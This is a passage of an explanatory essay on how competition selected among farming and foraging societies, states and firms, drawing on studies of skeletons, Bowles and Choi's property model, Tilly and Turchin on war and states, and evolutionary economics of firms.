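The gap may have been much smaller for someone choosing between planting a cereal and gathering the same cereal from the wild. In Bowles's hypothetical comparison for einkorn, an early wheat, farming gave 1,147 kilocalories per hour and gathering gave 1,074, but farming gave slightly less than gathering after he allowed for risk and delay. On these figures, farmers were worse off mainly because they gave up better wild foods, such as game.

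### Evidence from skeletons

Early farmers could have made up for low returns per hour by working longer, so low returns do not show that they went hungry. Skeletons are more direct evidence of health, because poor food and illness in childhood can make adults shorter and leave marks on bones and teeth. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review, reports that research since the 1980s has widely linked the arrival of farming with shorter people and more bone disease, though there are exceptions. In western Europe, some studies found that early farmers were on average about 10 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers.

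Genes could account for part of this difference, since the farmers who moved into Europe were not descended from the foragers already there. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict people's heights and found that predicted height fell sharply at the transition to farming. Anyone comparing skeletons alone would therefore attribute to farming a difference that came partly from ancestry.

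Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They studied 167 adults who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago and had left both DNA and measurable limb bones. They compared each person's height with the height predicted by their genes. After adjusting for these predictions, the 46 people from the Neolithic, when farming arrived, were on average 3.82 centimetres shorter than the 23 people from earlier periods. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

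But the genetic prediction explained only about 8% of the variation in height, so it could have missed many relevant genes. When Marciniak and colleagues added a control for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance rose to 12%. They note that this control may overcorrect, because it partly counts the same genes twice. They also cite a larger study by Cox and colleagues, which compared over 1,000 skeletons with over 1,000 genomes, mostly from other people, and found similar heights just before and after farming arrived in Europe. The evidence therefore favours, but doesn't establish, a modest loss of height beyond what ancestry explains.

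The marks of childhood illness are also hard to interpret. Of 18 Neolithic people whose skulls were complete enough to check, 14 had porous bone in the eye sockets or the skull, or bands of thin enamel on their teeth. But only five people from before farming could be checked, and three of them had such marks too. So did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, by which time heights had recovered. In larger collections, early farmers do tend to have more of these marks than the foragers before them.

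Even where health clearly declined, farming methods may not have been the direct cause. In New Scientist (2011), Bowles suggested that early farmers may have been unhealthy because they lived close to one another and to their animals. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, offers another explanation. It found that early farmers had smaller bodies while their population was growing, and proposes that women who had children at shorter intervals put energy into reproduction that would otherwise have gone into growth, though fighting off disease could have had a similar effect. If that is right, the higher birth rate that helped farming spread also made farmers smaller.

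### Newcomers and converts

Farming could have spread because farmers had more surviving children or because foragers copied them. The first would be the plainest form of selection. Copying a successful neighbour can also count as selection, but it would have left foragers more choice.

Ancient DNA suggests that farming spread through Europe largely by migration. Marciniak and colleagues describe substantial genetic evidence that incoming populations replaced earlier ones across much of the continent. The sharp drop in genetically predicted height supports this, because foragers who had only taken up farming would have kept their genes. Predicted height then rose during the Neolithic, probably because farmers had children with the remaining foragers.

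Genetic evidence does not show how farmers replaced foragers. Farmers might have killed foragers, infected them, driven them off good land or had more children than they did, and foragers would have had a different amount of choice in each case. Farming also did not cause every replacement. People from the steppe brought another large change in ancestry 4,000 to 5,000 years ago, long after Europeans had begun to farm.

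### Why anyone began

The first farmers must have been foragers themselves, so migration can't explain why they took up farming. They may have moved towards it in small steps without foreseeing the result. About 14,000 years ago, people at Jeftelik in Syria were already cutting wild cereals with sickles, though *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that this was a minor part of how they obtained plants. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes a long series of steps from gathering wild grass to growing a domesticated crop, with each step giving people a little more control over their food.

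Bowles finds the early steps towards farming easy to explain. A family that planted a small plot would give up only its least rewarding foraging, such as collecting tiny seeds, so a little farming could be worthwhile even if foraging was better on average. As the population grew, returning to foraging would become difficult. If 20 farming families lived on 60 square kilometres that had once fed one foraging family, they could not all go back. Each generation could therefore make a sensible choice and leave the next with fewer options.

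But the same reasoning makes a complete switch to farming harder to explain. The last wild foods a family gives up are the best ones, so we would expect most societies to mix farming and foraging. Bowles and Choi cite data on 870 small-scale societies, mostly from around the middle of the twentieth century. About 23% got at most 15% of their food from farming and herding, and another 23% got at least 85%. Only 21% were in the middle range, between 35% and 65%. The extremes are more common than this reasoning suggests, although the middle group is not negligible.

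Population pressure could also have pushed people toward farming, since wild food becomes scarcer as a region fills up. *Spread of the cycles* describes a critical population density at which some farming becomes worthwhile, and notes that societies have sometimes gone back from farming to foraging. But ages at death in ancient burials suggest that the population of the Levant, where farming first appeared, had been stable or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began. Population pressure may therefore be a better explanation for why farmers could not easily stop farming than for why they started.

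Climate is another possible explanation for why people began to farm. Archaeologists long thought that a cold period called the Younger Dryas, from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago, forced people to grow food. Bowles and Choi object that the first domesticated crops date from about 11,500 years ago, when the climate had become warmer and steadier. But they also say that people probably grew crops for many centuries before those crops became domesticated, so the earliest planting could fall within the cold period. In any case, a worldwide change in climate can't explain why so few groups independently took up farming. In 1770 Captain James Cook was puzzled that people in northern Australia did not farm, though the land looked suitable and people on nearby islands grew crops.

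Bowles and Choi's own explanation is that farming and private property depended on each other. Foragers commonly share large catches, but if a group also shares its harvests, its members have little reason to plant. Among the Batek of Malaysia, for example, people who had not helped grow crops claimed a share of them. But one person can't establish private property, because it works only if enough others respect it.

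In their model, people meet in pairs and divide what each has obtained. "Civic" players share equally, but fight anyone they recognise as having refused to share in the past. "Bourgeois" players defend what they have obtained and usually leave other people's goods alone, but with probability μ they dispute the other person's claim and fight for the goods. If each person's goods are worth v and the loser of a fight loses c, members of a wholly civic group get an average of v each, while members of a wholly bourgeois group get v − μc because some of them lose fights.

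Suppose v is 2, c is 4, and civic players have a 50% chance of recognising someone who refuses to share. If nobody disputes ownership (μ is 0), everyone gets 2 under either custom, and anyone who alone departs from it gets 1. Each custom therefore sustains itself, and a civic group becomes bourgeois only if more than half its members switch. If bourgeois players dispute half of all claims, members of a wholly bourgeois group get nothing on average, and the bourgeois custom is no longer stable.

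Bowles and Choi argue that crops and tame animals are easier to claim and defend than scattered wild food, which makes μ lower for farmers. Farming could therefore have spread within groups that already recognised property because it led to fewer fights, even if it produced no more food per hour. They think this happened among settled foragers at unusually rich sites who already owned houses and stores. The model would explain why the switch to farming was so rare and why many groups on good farmland never made it. But Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, acknowledge that evidence of property from before writing existed is hard to find, so the idea that property came first remains uncertain.

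The case against the theory that rulers forced people to start farming is stronger. The first states in southwest Asia appeared about 6,000 years after the first domesticated crops, and people in highland New Guinea farmed without a state until European colonisation.

### Whether farming was a mistake

Jared Diamond, a popular writer on human history, called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race." Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose this path for humanity. Stone Age people had no way to agree across continents to remain foragers.

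Diamond's phrase implies that farming harmed people and that someone made an error. The evidence of harm is fairly good for many early farming communities, but the extent of the harm is uncertain and varied by region. Calorie counts and bones also leave out much that people value. If parents wanted more children, for instance, settled life let them have more, even if the children grew up shorter.

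Assadi is right about the overall outcome, but people did make many of the smaller choices that led to it, such as sowing a plot, guarding a store or staying through another winter. Each of these choices could have been reasonable. The foragers whom farmers displaced had much less choice. Where farmers were absent or not too strong, foragers could refuse to farm for a very long time. In Australia, and in parts of California and the Western Cape of South Africa, people were still foraging on good farmland when Europeans arrived with the backing of states. This supports Assadi's view that people's freedom to keep their way of life depended on how much competition they faced.

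His claim about what people would have chosen is harder to support. He concedes in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that no memoirs survive from people who became farmers reluctantly. But his main concern is whether people had any real power to choose, so the spread of farming can show the power of competition even if farming made people better off.

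Whether farming left people better off depends on whose lives we compare. The displaced foragers probably lost the most, and many early farmers lost some of their health, which their descendants slowly regained. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and describe a recovery in growth that took about 6,000 years, or some 240 generations. People today also have cities, writing and modern medicine, which foraging bands could not have supported. Most people alive today would never have been born if everyone had kept foraging, because foraging could have fed only a small fraction of today's population.

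Assadi prefers to ask what people would have chosen beforehand, because he expects the inhabitants of almost any future to find their own way of life reasonable. That is a good reason to distrust farmers' descendants when they praise farming. But foragers too would have wanted fewer of their children to die, so some of the later gains do not depend on tastes that farming created. Still, those gains came thousands of years after farming had spread across Europe, so they cannot explain why it spread, and they did not help the foragers who lost their land.

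## States and war: which institutions survived

Once farmers held most of the good land, they competed with one another. Chiefdoms, kingdoms and empires absorbed independent villages, and larger polities (politically independent societies) took over smaller ones until states covered nearly all the habitable world. Losing a war can end a polity within months, so selection should be easier to see among polities than among canoes or keyboards.

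### Conquest, collapse and imitation

Cultural group selection is the spread of customs or institutions because the groups that have them outlast or absorb other groups, or because other groups imitate them. An institution can spread by conquest, as when Napoleon's armies carried French civil law into the Rhineland and northern Italy. It can also spread when a rival state collapses through debt, famine or civil war and neighbours with sturdier institutions take over its land and people. Or it can spread by imitation, as when Prussia, after Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, abolished serfdom and later introduced general conscription, partly on the French model.

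States that copy a rival's institutions have more choice than states that are conquered. Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) point out that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that group selection may not explain which traits they adopt. Prussia, for example, copied French conscription but kept its king.

These routes matter only if groups stay different, and migration and marriage tend to blend neighbours' customs. But a custom can survive this mixing if it sustains itself, as sharing and private property both do in Bowles and Choi's model. Newcomers then conform, so two neighbouring groups can exchange members for generations and still keep opposite customs.

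### Group extinction in New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated how fast competition between groups can spread a custom, using ethnographers' reports from parts of New Guinea where small groups had recently been at war. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the area. A group could disappear without all its members dying, since survivors often joined relatives or allies elsewhere. From these rates, Soltis and colleagues inferred that a single custom that helped its group would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

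Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Suppose a tenth of groups have a custom that fully protects them, a tenth of the other groups disappear in each generation, and the survivors fill the vacant land in proportion to their numbers. The custom then takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years, to reach nine-tenths of groups. If a fifth of the unprotected groups disappear each generation, it takes about 500 years. Real customs would usually spread more slowly, because groups also disappear for reasons unrelated to the custom, such as small numbers or bad luck.

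Soltis and colleagues concluded that group extinction is too slow to explain customs that change within decades, though it could help explain institutions that took millennia to develop. People can change a custom much faster by discussing it. *Emergency Decisions, Cultural-Selection Mechanics, and Group Selection* (Boehm 1996) examines accounts of three tribal societies whose members debated what to do in an emergency. If a meeting can settle on a better custom in a few days, group extinction is needed to explain much less of how customs change.

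### From 500 political units to 25

The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. This is a net loss of about 17% per 25-year generation, which is within the New Guinea range, although the European units were far larger.

Tilly's explanation, set out most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), begins with the rising cost of war. To pay for cannon, fortresses and professional soldiers, rulers needed more tax and credit, so they built treasuries, courts and bureaucracies. These outlasted each war and made the next one easier to fight. In Tilly's summary, "war made the state, and the state made war." Russian rulers had few rich towns to tax and relied on coercing peasants, while Venice had plenty of money but few people. France and England had both wealth and large populations, and could support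 armies that smaller or poorer rivals could not match. Tilly stressed that nobody designed the resulting kind of state, whose main parts were largely by-products of rulers' efforts to pay for armies.

Poland shows what could happen to a country that did not build up its taxes and army as its rivals did. In the eighteenth century, its nobles kept taxes low and the army small, and a single member of parliament could block legislation. Reformers abolished this veto in the constitution of 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Russia had earlier insisted that Poland keep the veto, so a competitor had prevented Poland from copying stronger institutions. Poland's position between three powerful neighbours also makes it hard to say how much its institutions contributed to its fall.

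Many of the 500 units never lost a war of their own. England and Scotland came under one king in 1603 through inheritance. In 1803 the Holy Roman Empire abolished more than 100 small German territories, mostly to compensate princes who had lost land to France.

Hendrik Spruyt, a political scientist, makes a broader objection in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). Territorial kingdoms had two main rivals in late medieval Europe: city-states such as Venice, and leagues of towns such as the Hanseatic League, which dominated trade in the Baltic. The league was strong enough to defeat Denmark in a war that ended in 1370. In Spruyt's account, it was weak because it had no central authority to make its members keep agreements, share costs or use common weights and coins. Foreign rulers could not be sure which towns a treaty would bind. Kings could bind their whole territory to a treaty,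 and they preferred to deal with governments that could do the same. City-states, which had a clear government, lasted longer than leagues. Some towns left the league for the protection of a territorial prince.

In Spruyt's account, polities are still selected, but for their ability to govern trade and keep promises. That is closer to what merchants wanted than Tilly's criterion, the ability to pay for cannon. Force is still hard to rule out entirely. Ivan III closed the Hanseatic League's office in Novgorod in 1494, and Elizabeth I closed its London base in 1598. Neither needed to defeat the league in battle, but both had the power to shut its merchants out.

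### Horses, iron and empires

Tilly and Spruyt drew on a few centuries of European history. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin and his collaborators have tried to test the role of war across much larger areas and longer periods. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE on a map of squares 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square begins as its own polity and can hold two kinds of traits: military technologies, and institutions that help large numbers of people cooperate. The institutions are a burden to maintain, so polities tend to lose them.

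Polities in the simulation attack their neighbours. Larger ones with more cooperative institutions are more likely to win, and mountains help defenders. The winner annexes the losing square and sometimes replaces the institutions there with its own, more often if it has better military technology. Large polities without enough cooperative institutions tend to break apart. Military technology starts near the Eurasian steppe, where people rode horses, and spreads outward from there.

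The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, but only 16% without the spread of military technology. The programmers knew that cavalry had come from the steppe and built this into the starting conditions. The result therefore shows that war and institutional selection could have produced the historical pattern, provided that cavalry started on the steppe. James Bennett later extended the model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, adding nomadic confederations and reproducing much of the timing of the rise of large states over 3,000 years.

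Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, statistically tested possible causes of social complexity using Seshat, a database of past societies. Their data covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the specialisation of its government, then tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes to find which combination best predicted these measures a century later.

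Factors related to farming and war were the best predictors. The strongest was the joint spread of iron and cavalry, and the range of military technology in use, crop yields and the time since farming began also helped. Irrigation, markets, money, belief in punishing gods, and growing cereals rather than root crops had no consistent effect. One hypothesis in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* is that cereals led to states because rulers could easily tax them.

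For size, the best model was:

S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C

S is a society's size now and S′ is its predicted size a century later, both on a scale where each point is roughly a tenfold increase. A is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming began, and C is 0 before iron and cavalry arrive and 2 once both have. The S² term slows growth as societies get larger, so size settles at a level that depends on the other factors.

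In a region with a yield of one tonne per hectare and 3,000 years of farming, S settles at about 4.6 without iron and cavalry. When both arrive, that level rises to 6.0, which makes societies roughly 27 times as large. Societies grow toward that size gradually, reaching about nine times their original size after four centuries. This fits the historical record reasonably well, as Turchin and colleagues found that empires of unprecedented size arose three or four centuries after cavalry reached each major part of Eurasia.

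Cavalry is a useful test because stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, so large states cannot have caused its invention. But it spread from one place along a few routes, so its arrivals in neighbouring regions are not fully independent tests. Anything else that spread along the same routes in the same centuries might explain part of the effect attributed to cavalry.

The 2022 test also did not track which polities fell, or whose institutions their successors kept. Horses can enlarge a state by moving soldiers and messages faster, without any selection among institutions. The Aztecs are evidence for this reading. Their capital had at least 150,000 people and their weapons were effective, but their armies and supplies moved on foot, and they controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Turchin and colleagues themselves attribute this to transport, and note that the only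 very large empire in the Americas, the Inca empire, had llamas. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2026) replies that llamas do little to explain such a vast and varied empire.

### The reliability of the database

Seshat turns scattered and disputed evidence into codes, and correcting one error in this process has already reversed a major result. A 2019 paper in Nature by several of Seshat's founders reported that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, recount that Bret Beheim, co-author of the canoe study, and his colleagues found that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the original team had treated missing evidence as evidence that no such belief existed. When Beheim's team used only the observed data,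 they got the opposite result. The original team retracted the paper in 2021.

Another group of critics, led by Edward Slingerland, questioned how much the database relied on research assistants rather than specialists, how it divided history into periods, and whether it had copied codes from one period to another. *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) replied to these criticisms. Unlike the retracted paper, the 2022 test filled gaps in the data many times with plausible values and checked how much the results varied. This is better than treating every gap as an absence, but it cannot correct the bias that arises because some facts are more likely to survive than others. For example, writing and monuments leave more traces than oral agreements do.

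Researchers also dispute what the data can prove. In 2026 the economist Oded Galor, in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, contested the conclusions of Turchin's group. So did the archaeologist Gary Feinman and the anthropologist Nikolay Kradin, who had co-authored the 2022 test. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos make the general objection that an association recurring across many societies does not by itself demonstrate a mechanism.

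### When competition sets the path of technology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, generalised the argument about war in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that military and economic competition narrows the range of outcomes over centuries, because it removes societies that choose weaker technologies or forces them to change course. He calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Historians of technology often reject the idea that technology develops along a fixed path and remakes society, because close study of any invention reveals people arguing and choosing. Dafoe replies that both views can be right at different scales, since people within one country have many options over a few decades.

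Hawaii had at least four chiefdoms when James Cook arrived in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, Kamehameha I used them to unite the islands. Another chief might have won, and the kingdom might then have had different laws. But with guns for sale and several chiefs at war, it was much less likely that none of them would buy any.

Besides scale, the argument requires competition strong enough to harm those who hold back, and technology that makes a real difference to wealth or military power. Japan, protected by the sea, could restrict firearms for a long time. Dafoe's mechanism therefore predicts armies and factories better than it predicts religions, styles of dress or constitutional details. Even under strong pressure, a ruler who sees a threat has to work out how to respond. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often lost complexity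 as well as gained it, partly because people could not always design institutions that worked for larger territories.

### What subjects got from the winners

Strong states made daily life safer by reducing homicide. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that western Europe had roughly 20 to 40 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages, and about 1 in the mid-twentieth century. The medieval figures are rough, and better medicine accounts for part of the fall. But rulers also disarmed private armies and replaced feuds with courts, often because they wanted no rivals in the use of force.

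According to the historian John Brewer, between 75% and 85% of British government spending from 1688 to 1783 went on the army, the navy or debts from earlier wars. Much of this was negative-sum competition between the powers. People could not easily opt out of living under a state, but James C. Scott argues in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many people in the hills of Southeast Asia deliberately lived where tax collectors and recruiters could hardly reach them. They gave up fertile valleys to do so, which is some evidence that they placed little value on the state's services.

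Tilly thought that war also gave subjects bargaining power. Rulers who needed taxes and soldiers had to grant parliaments and legal rights in return, and later pensions and votes. This probably helped people most where rulers depended on their cooperation, because a ruler who could live off mines or foreign loans had less reason to bargain.

In the 2022 test of Seshat data, roads, water supplies, food stores and other public works did not predict later growth in a society's size or government once the test accounted for farming and war. This is some evidence that states did not grow by serving their people. Turchin and colleagues think such services helped maintain large states after other forces had created them. If so, selection favoured public works when they kept an empire together, whether or not its subjects would have chosen to live in it.

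Large states can keep the peace across a wide area, but they also fight each other with armies of millions. They do not seem to be consistently more or less restrained than small societies in whom they kill. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* tested whether complex societies kill more indiscriminately, because they fight on a larger scale, or less so, because formal armies distinguish soldiers from civilians, and found no strong relationship.

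### Whether conquest still decides

If conquest was the main force deciding which institutions survived, that force has weakened greatly since 1945. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 had died, about three-quarters of them violently. Nearly all the violent deaths came before the end of the Second World War. Since then, the lasting conquest of a recognised state has become very rare, and the clearest example is South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition reversed this within seven months.

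Fazal's findings also cast doubt on how well conquest selected among institutions in the earlier period. Buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, so even a well-run state could die because of its location. In Price's equation, such deaths favour an institution only if it makes a state less exposed to these rivalries.

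She attributes much of the change since 1945 to a norm against conquest, backed by the United States. Nuclear weapons and the falling value of land relative to trade may also have contributed, and these causes are hard to separate. Powerful states still intervene abroad, but they more often replace a government than abolish a country. States also still collapse and copy one another. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without being conquered, and many of its successors adopted markets and elections, at least for a time. The number of states has grown since 1945, the opposite of Tilly's trend. The United Nations had 51 founding members that year and has 193 members today.

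Weaker selection among states has not always served people well. In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), Jeffrey Herbst argues that fixed borders let African governments survive without the tax systems and administrations that war had forced European rulers to build. Foreign recognition preserved states even when they controlled little beyond their capitals. Africans escaped many wars of conquest, but often had poor public services and suffered civil wars instead.

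Conquest has not disappeared. Dan Altman (2020) found that since 1918 attempts to take whole countries had become rare, while seizures of small areas had continued. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and in September claimed to annex four regions, none of which it fully controlled. Fazal warned that year that the norm against conquest could erode if such a conquest succeeded. The norm mostly protects governments that other states already accept, much as Europe's kings preferred to deal with one another rather than with the Hanseatic towns. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh, whose Armenian government no UN member had recognised, and more than 100,000 people fled.

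## Firms in markets: what competition selects for

Firms disappear far more often than recognised states now do. In the United States, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and roughly half within five. Firms are also numerous, keep accounts and copy one another's methods, so selection should be easier to measure among them than among states. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition selects among firms and, if so, what it favours.

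### Survivors and maximisers

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Critics object that managers cannot know which of their options will earn the most. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) replied that economists can make useful predictions even if managers don't know this. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight when they were just lucky.

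The same reasoning can predict how an industry responds to change. Suppose wages rise and no employer changes his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. Alchian then added deliberate behaviour. Firms imitate successful rivals, which he treated as the counterpart of heredity, and they innovate, sometimes by accident when they copy badly.

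Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops once the two players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, Alchian reported, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and about a dozen after a thousand. The standard formula gives numbers nearer 80 and 8, which support the same conclusion. A firm that has lasted a century may simply have been lucky, and we can't judge how likely that is without knowing how many firms started.

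Milton Friedman (1953) drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian. He argued that businesses prosper when they act as if they were maximising returns and lose resources when they don't, so economists can safely assume that firms maximise profit. He dismissed surveys of how businessmen make decisions, comparing them to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. Alchian thought a firm needed only to make a profit by doing better than its actual rivals, just as a slow runner can win a race against slower ones.

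Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, rejected the biological comparison in 1952. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she thought it left out the main explanation for what firms do, which is that people run them to make money. She also objected on political grounds that talk of natural selection gave the growth of big business an "aura of naturalness" and distracted people from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who compared building a large business to producing a perfect rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

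Managers act with purpose, as Penrose argued, and this limits what selection can explain but doesn't rule it out. The same is true of the fisherman who designs his own hooks. Penrose's political objection seems right whether or not selection occurs. Rockefeller's rose analogy even supports it, since a gardener decides which buds to cut. Penrose later became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics, and Levallois quotes her 1995 praise for its growth.

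### A model of firms that inherit routines

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed these ideas into a working model, most fully in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their model, firms carry routines from one period to the next, much as organisms carry genes. In *Theorizing About Economic Change*, Nelson describes routines for producing goods, deciding how much to invest and searching for better methods.

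In each round of the model, firms produce whatever their machines and methods allow. Their total output determines the price, which determines each firm's profit. Profitable firms buy more machines, while firms that lose money let theirs wear out. Firms then search for better methods by doing their own research or studying rivals, and chance affects what they find. The next round starts with the new machines and methods.

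Suppose firms A and B have 100 machines each, and every machine costs $10 a year to run. A makes 11 units a year on each machine and B makes 10. If customers spend $2,100 a year, the 2,100 units sell for $1 each, so A earns $1 per machine and B breaks even. A spends its $100 profit on ten more machines at $10 each. The next year, total output is 2,210 units and the price falls to about 95 cents. B now loses about 50 cents on every machine, although its machines make as much as before. B must improve its method, copy A's or shrink.

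If we treat the machines as the population in Price's equation, the growth in A's share of machines is selection. A change in how B uses its existing machines is transmission, unless we also count B's copying as a success for A's method. It makes sense to count machines rather than firms because a routine that one giant firm uses may matter more than a routine that 50 small firms share.

The model reproduced the broad pattern of growth in rich countries, in which wages, output per worker and machinery per worker rise while the return on capital stays fairly steady. This is weak evidence for the model, because standard growth theory predicts the same pattern. Better evidence is that firms in the same industry continue to differ widely in productivity, which standard theory has trouble explaining.

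Nelson accepts that people in an economy often innovate and select deliberately, with good knowledge of what they are doing. He also thinks the model fits medicine and defence poorly, because professional judgment and politics largely decide what survives there. A later model by Gerald Silverberg, Giovanni Dosi and Luigi Orsenigo, which Nelson describes, allows firms to look ahead. A firm can use profits from today's best technology to practise with another that is worse now but has more potential. The firm may gain a lasting lead, or its rivals may learn from its experience for free and overtake it. If no firm takes the risk, the better technology never develops.

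### Why firms that maximise profit might not last

In one of Nelson and Winter's simpler models, firms reinvest their earnings, and those that maximise profit eventually dominate. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite result by letting owners take money out. In their model, a firm's earnings vary at random, and its owner decides how much to pay out and keep in reserve. The firm fails if the reserve runs out. "Profit" here means the total the firm is expected to pay out over its life, with earlier payments counting for more.

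Each extra dollar kept in the firm adds less to future earnings than the one before, so beyond some level a dollar is worth more paid out than kept. An owner who maximises profit lets the firm's reserve grow to that level and then pays out everything above it. Since the reserve never exceeds that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually wipe it out.

Suppose a firm has a reserve of $5 million. Each year it has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. If it pays out everything above $5 million, it will fail after about 74 years on average. If it keeps all its earnings, it has about an 87% chance of never failing. It can also pay out any steady amount below its average earnings and still have some chance of never failing.

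A cautious firm can still attract investors. Dutta and Radner point out that the most productive firms can earn more than the return investors demand and use the difference to build up reserves. If new cautious firms and new profit-maximising firms keep entering the market, the cautious ones that never fail accumulate, while the profit-maximising ones keep failing. The share of surviving firms that maximise profit therefore falls towards zero.

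In this model, Friedman's argument works only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, which would leave no firm with a surplus to hoard. Dutta and Radner also accept that the threat of takeovers might restrain owners who hoard. Firms in their model compete for investors but not for customers, whereas a real firm with a large reserve might lose business to a rival that charged less. The result also concerns the very long run, and few industries stay the same for even 74 years.

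The model shows that survival alone is not evidence of profit maximisation, though it doesn't show that profit-maximising firms are dying out in practice. The firms that last forever in the model are those that pay out less than would be best for their investors, so what helps a firm last differs from what its owners want.

### How strong selection is

Selection must be fairly slow if inefficient firms can survive for years. The economist Chad Syverson compared American manufacturing plants within narrowly defined industries, using data from 1977. In the average industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow later found average gaps of more than five to one in China and India.

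Some of this gap arises because economists often measure output by sales revenue, which makes a plant look more productive if it can charge higher prices. In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated prices from quantities for simple products such as concrete and sugar, and found that differences in demand affected a plant's survival more than differences in efficiency did. A plant with loyal customers or a better location can therefore outlast a more efficient rival.

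Competition seems to remove some inefficient plants. Trucks can't carry wet concrete far, so each American city has its own market for it. Syverson found that where demand was dense and customers could easily switch suppliers, concrete plants were more productive on average and fewer were very unproductive.

Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan measured how much selection contributed to productivity growth in American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. Plants that improved their own productivity accounted for 48% of the growth, and another 34% came from improving plants also gaining share of output. New plants replacing those that closed contributed 26%. Shifts of output towards plants that were more productive at the start contributed minus 8%, because those plants lost share of output on average.

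In Price's equation, both the 48% and the 34% count as transmission, because the plants themselves changed. That leaves only about 18% for selection, though new plants are hard to fit into the equation unless we can say which older plants they descend from. The same researchers found a very different pattern in American retail in the 1990s, where nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from stores opening and closing, as branches of national chains replaced less productive independent shops.

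Newer estimates also attribute much of growth to improvement within firms. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) studied American private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They inferred that existing firms produced most of the growth, and that firms improving their own products contributed more than firms taking over rivals' products. Selection may also have weakened. Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020) found that productivity differences between American businesses had widened since the 1980s, while hiring had become less responsive to a business's productivity.

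An experiment with weaving firms near Mumbai helps explain why better methods can spread slowly. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave some plants free management consulting, which raised their productivity by about 17% in the first year. Competition had not forced the firms to adopt better methods earlier, partly because owners rarely trusted managers from outside the family. This limited how far a well-run firm could grow and take customers from a badly run one.

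When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few had spread to other firms in the study. Copying was therefore fairly good within firms but poor between them, and a successful method would need to be copied between firms to spread through an industry.

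### Whose interests win

Even weak selection can matter over decades. A firm survives only if customers buy its products, workers accept its jobs and the law lets it operate. If these conditions reflect what people want, competition can serve people even though no one directs the outcome. In the example of firms A and B, customers got the same product for 5% less. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. Workers also benefit when employers compete for them. People would lose some of this protection if firms stopped needing them as workers and customers.

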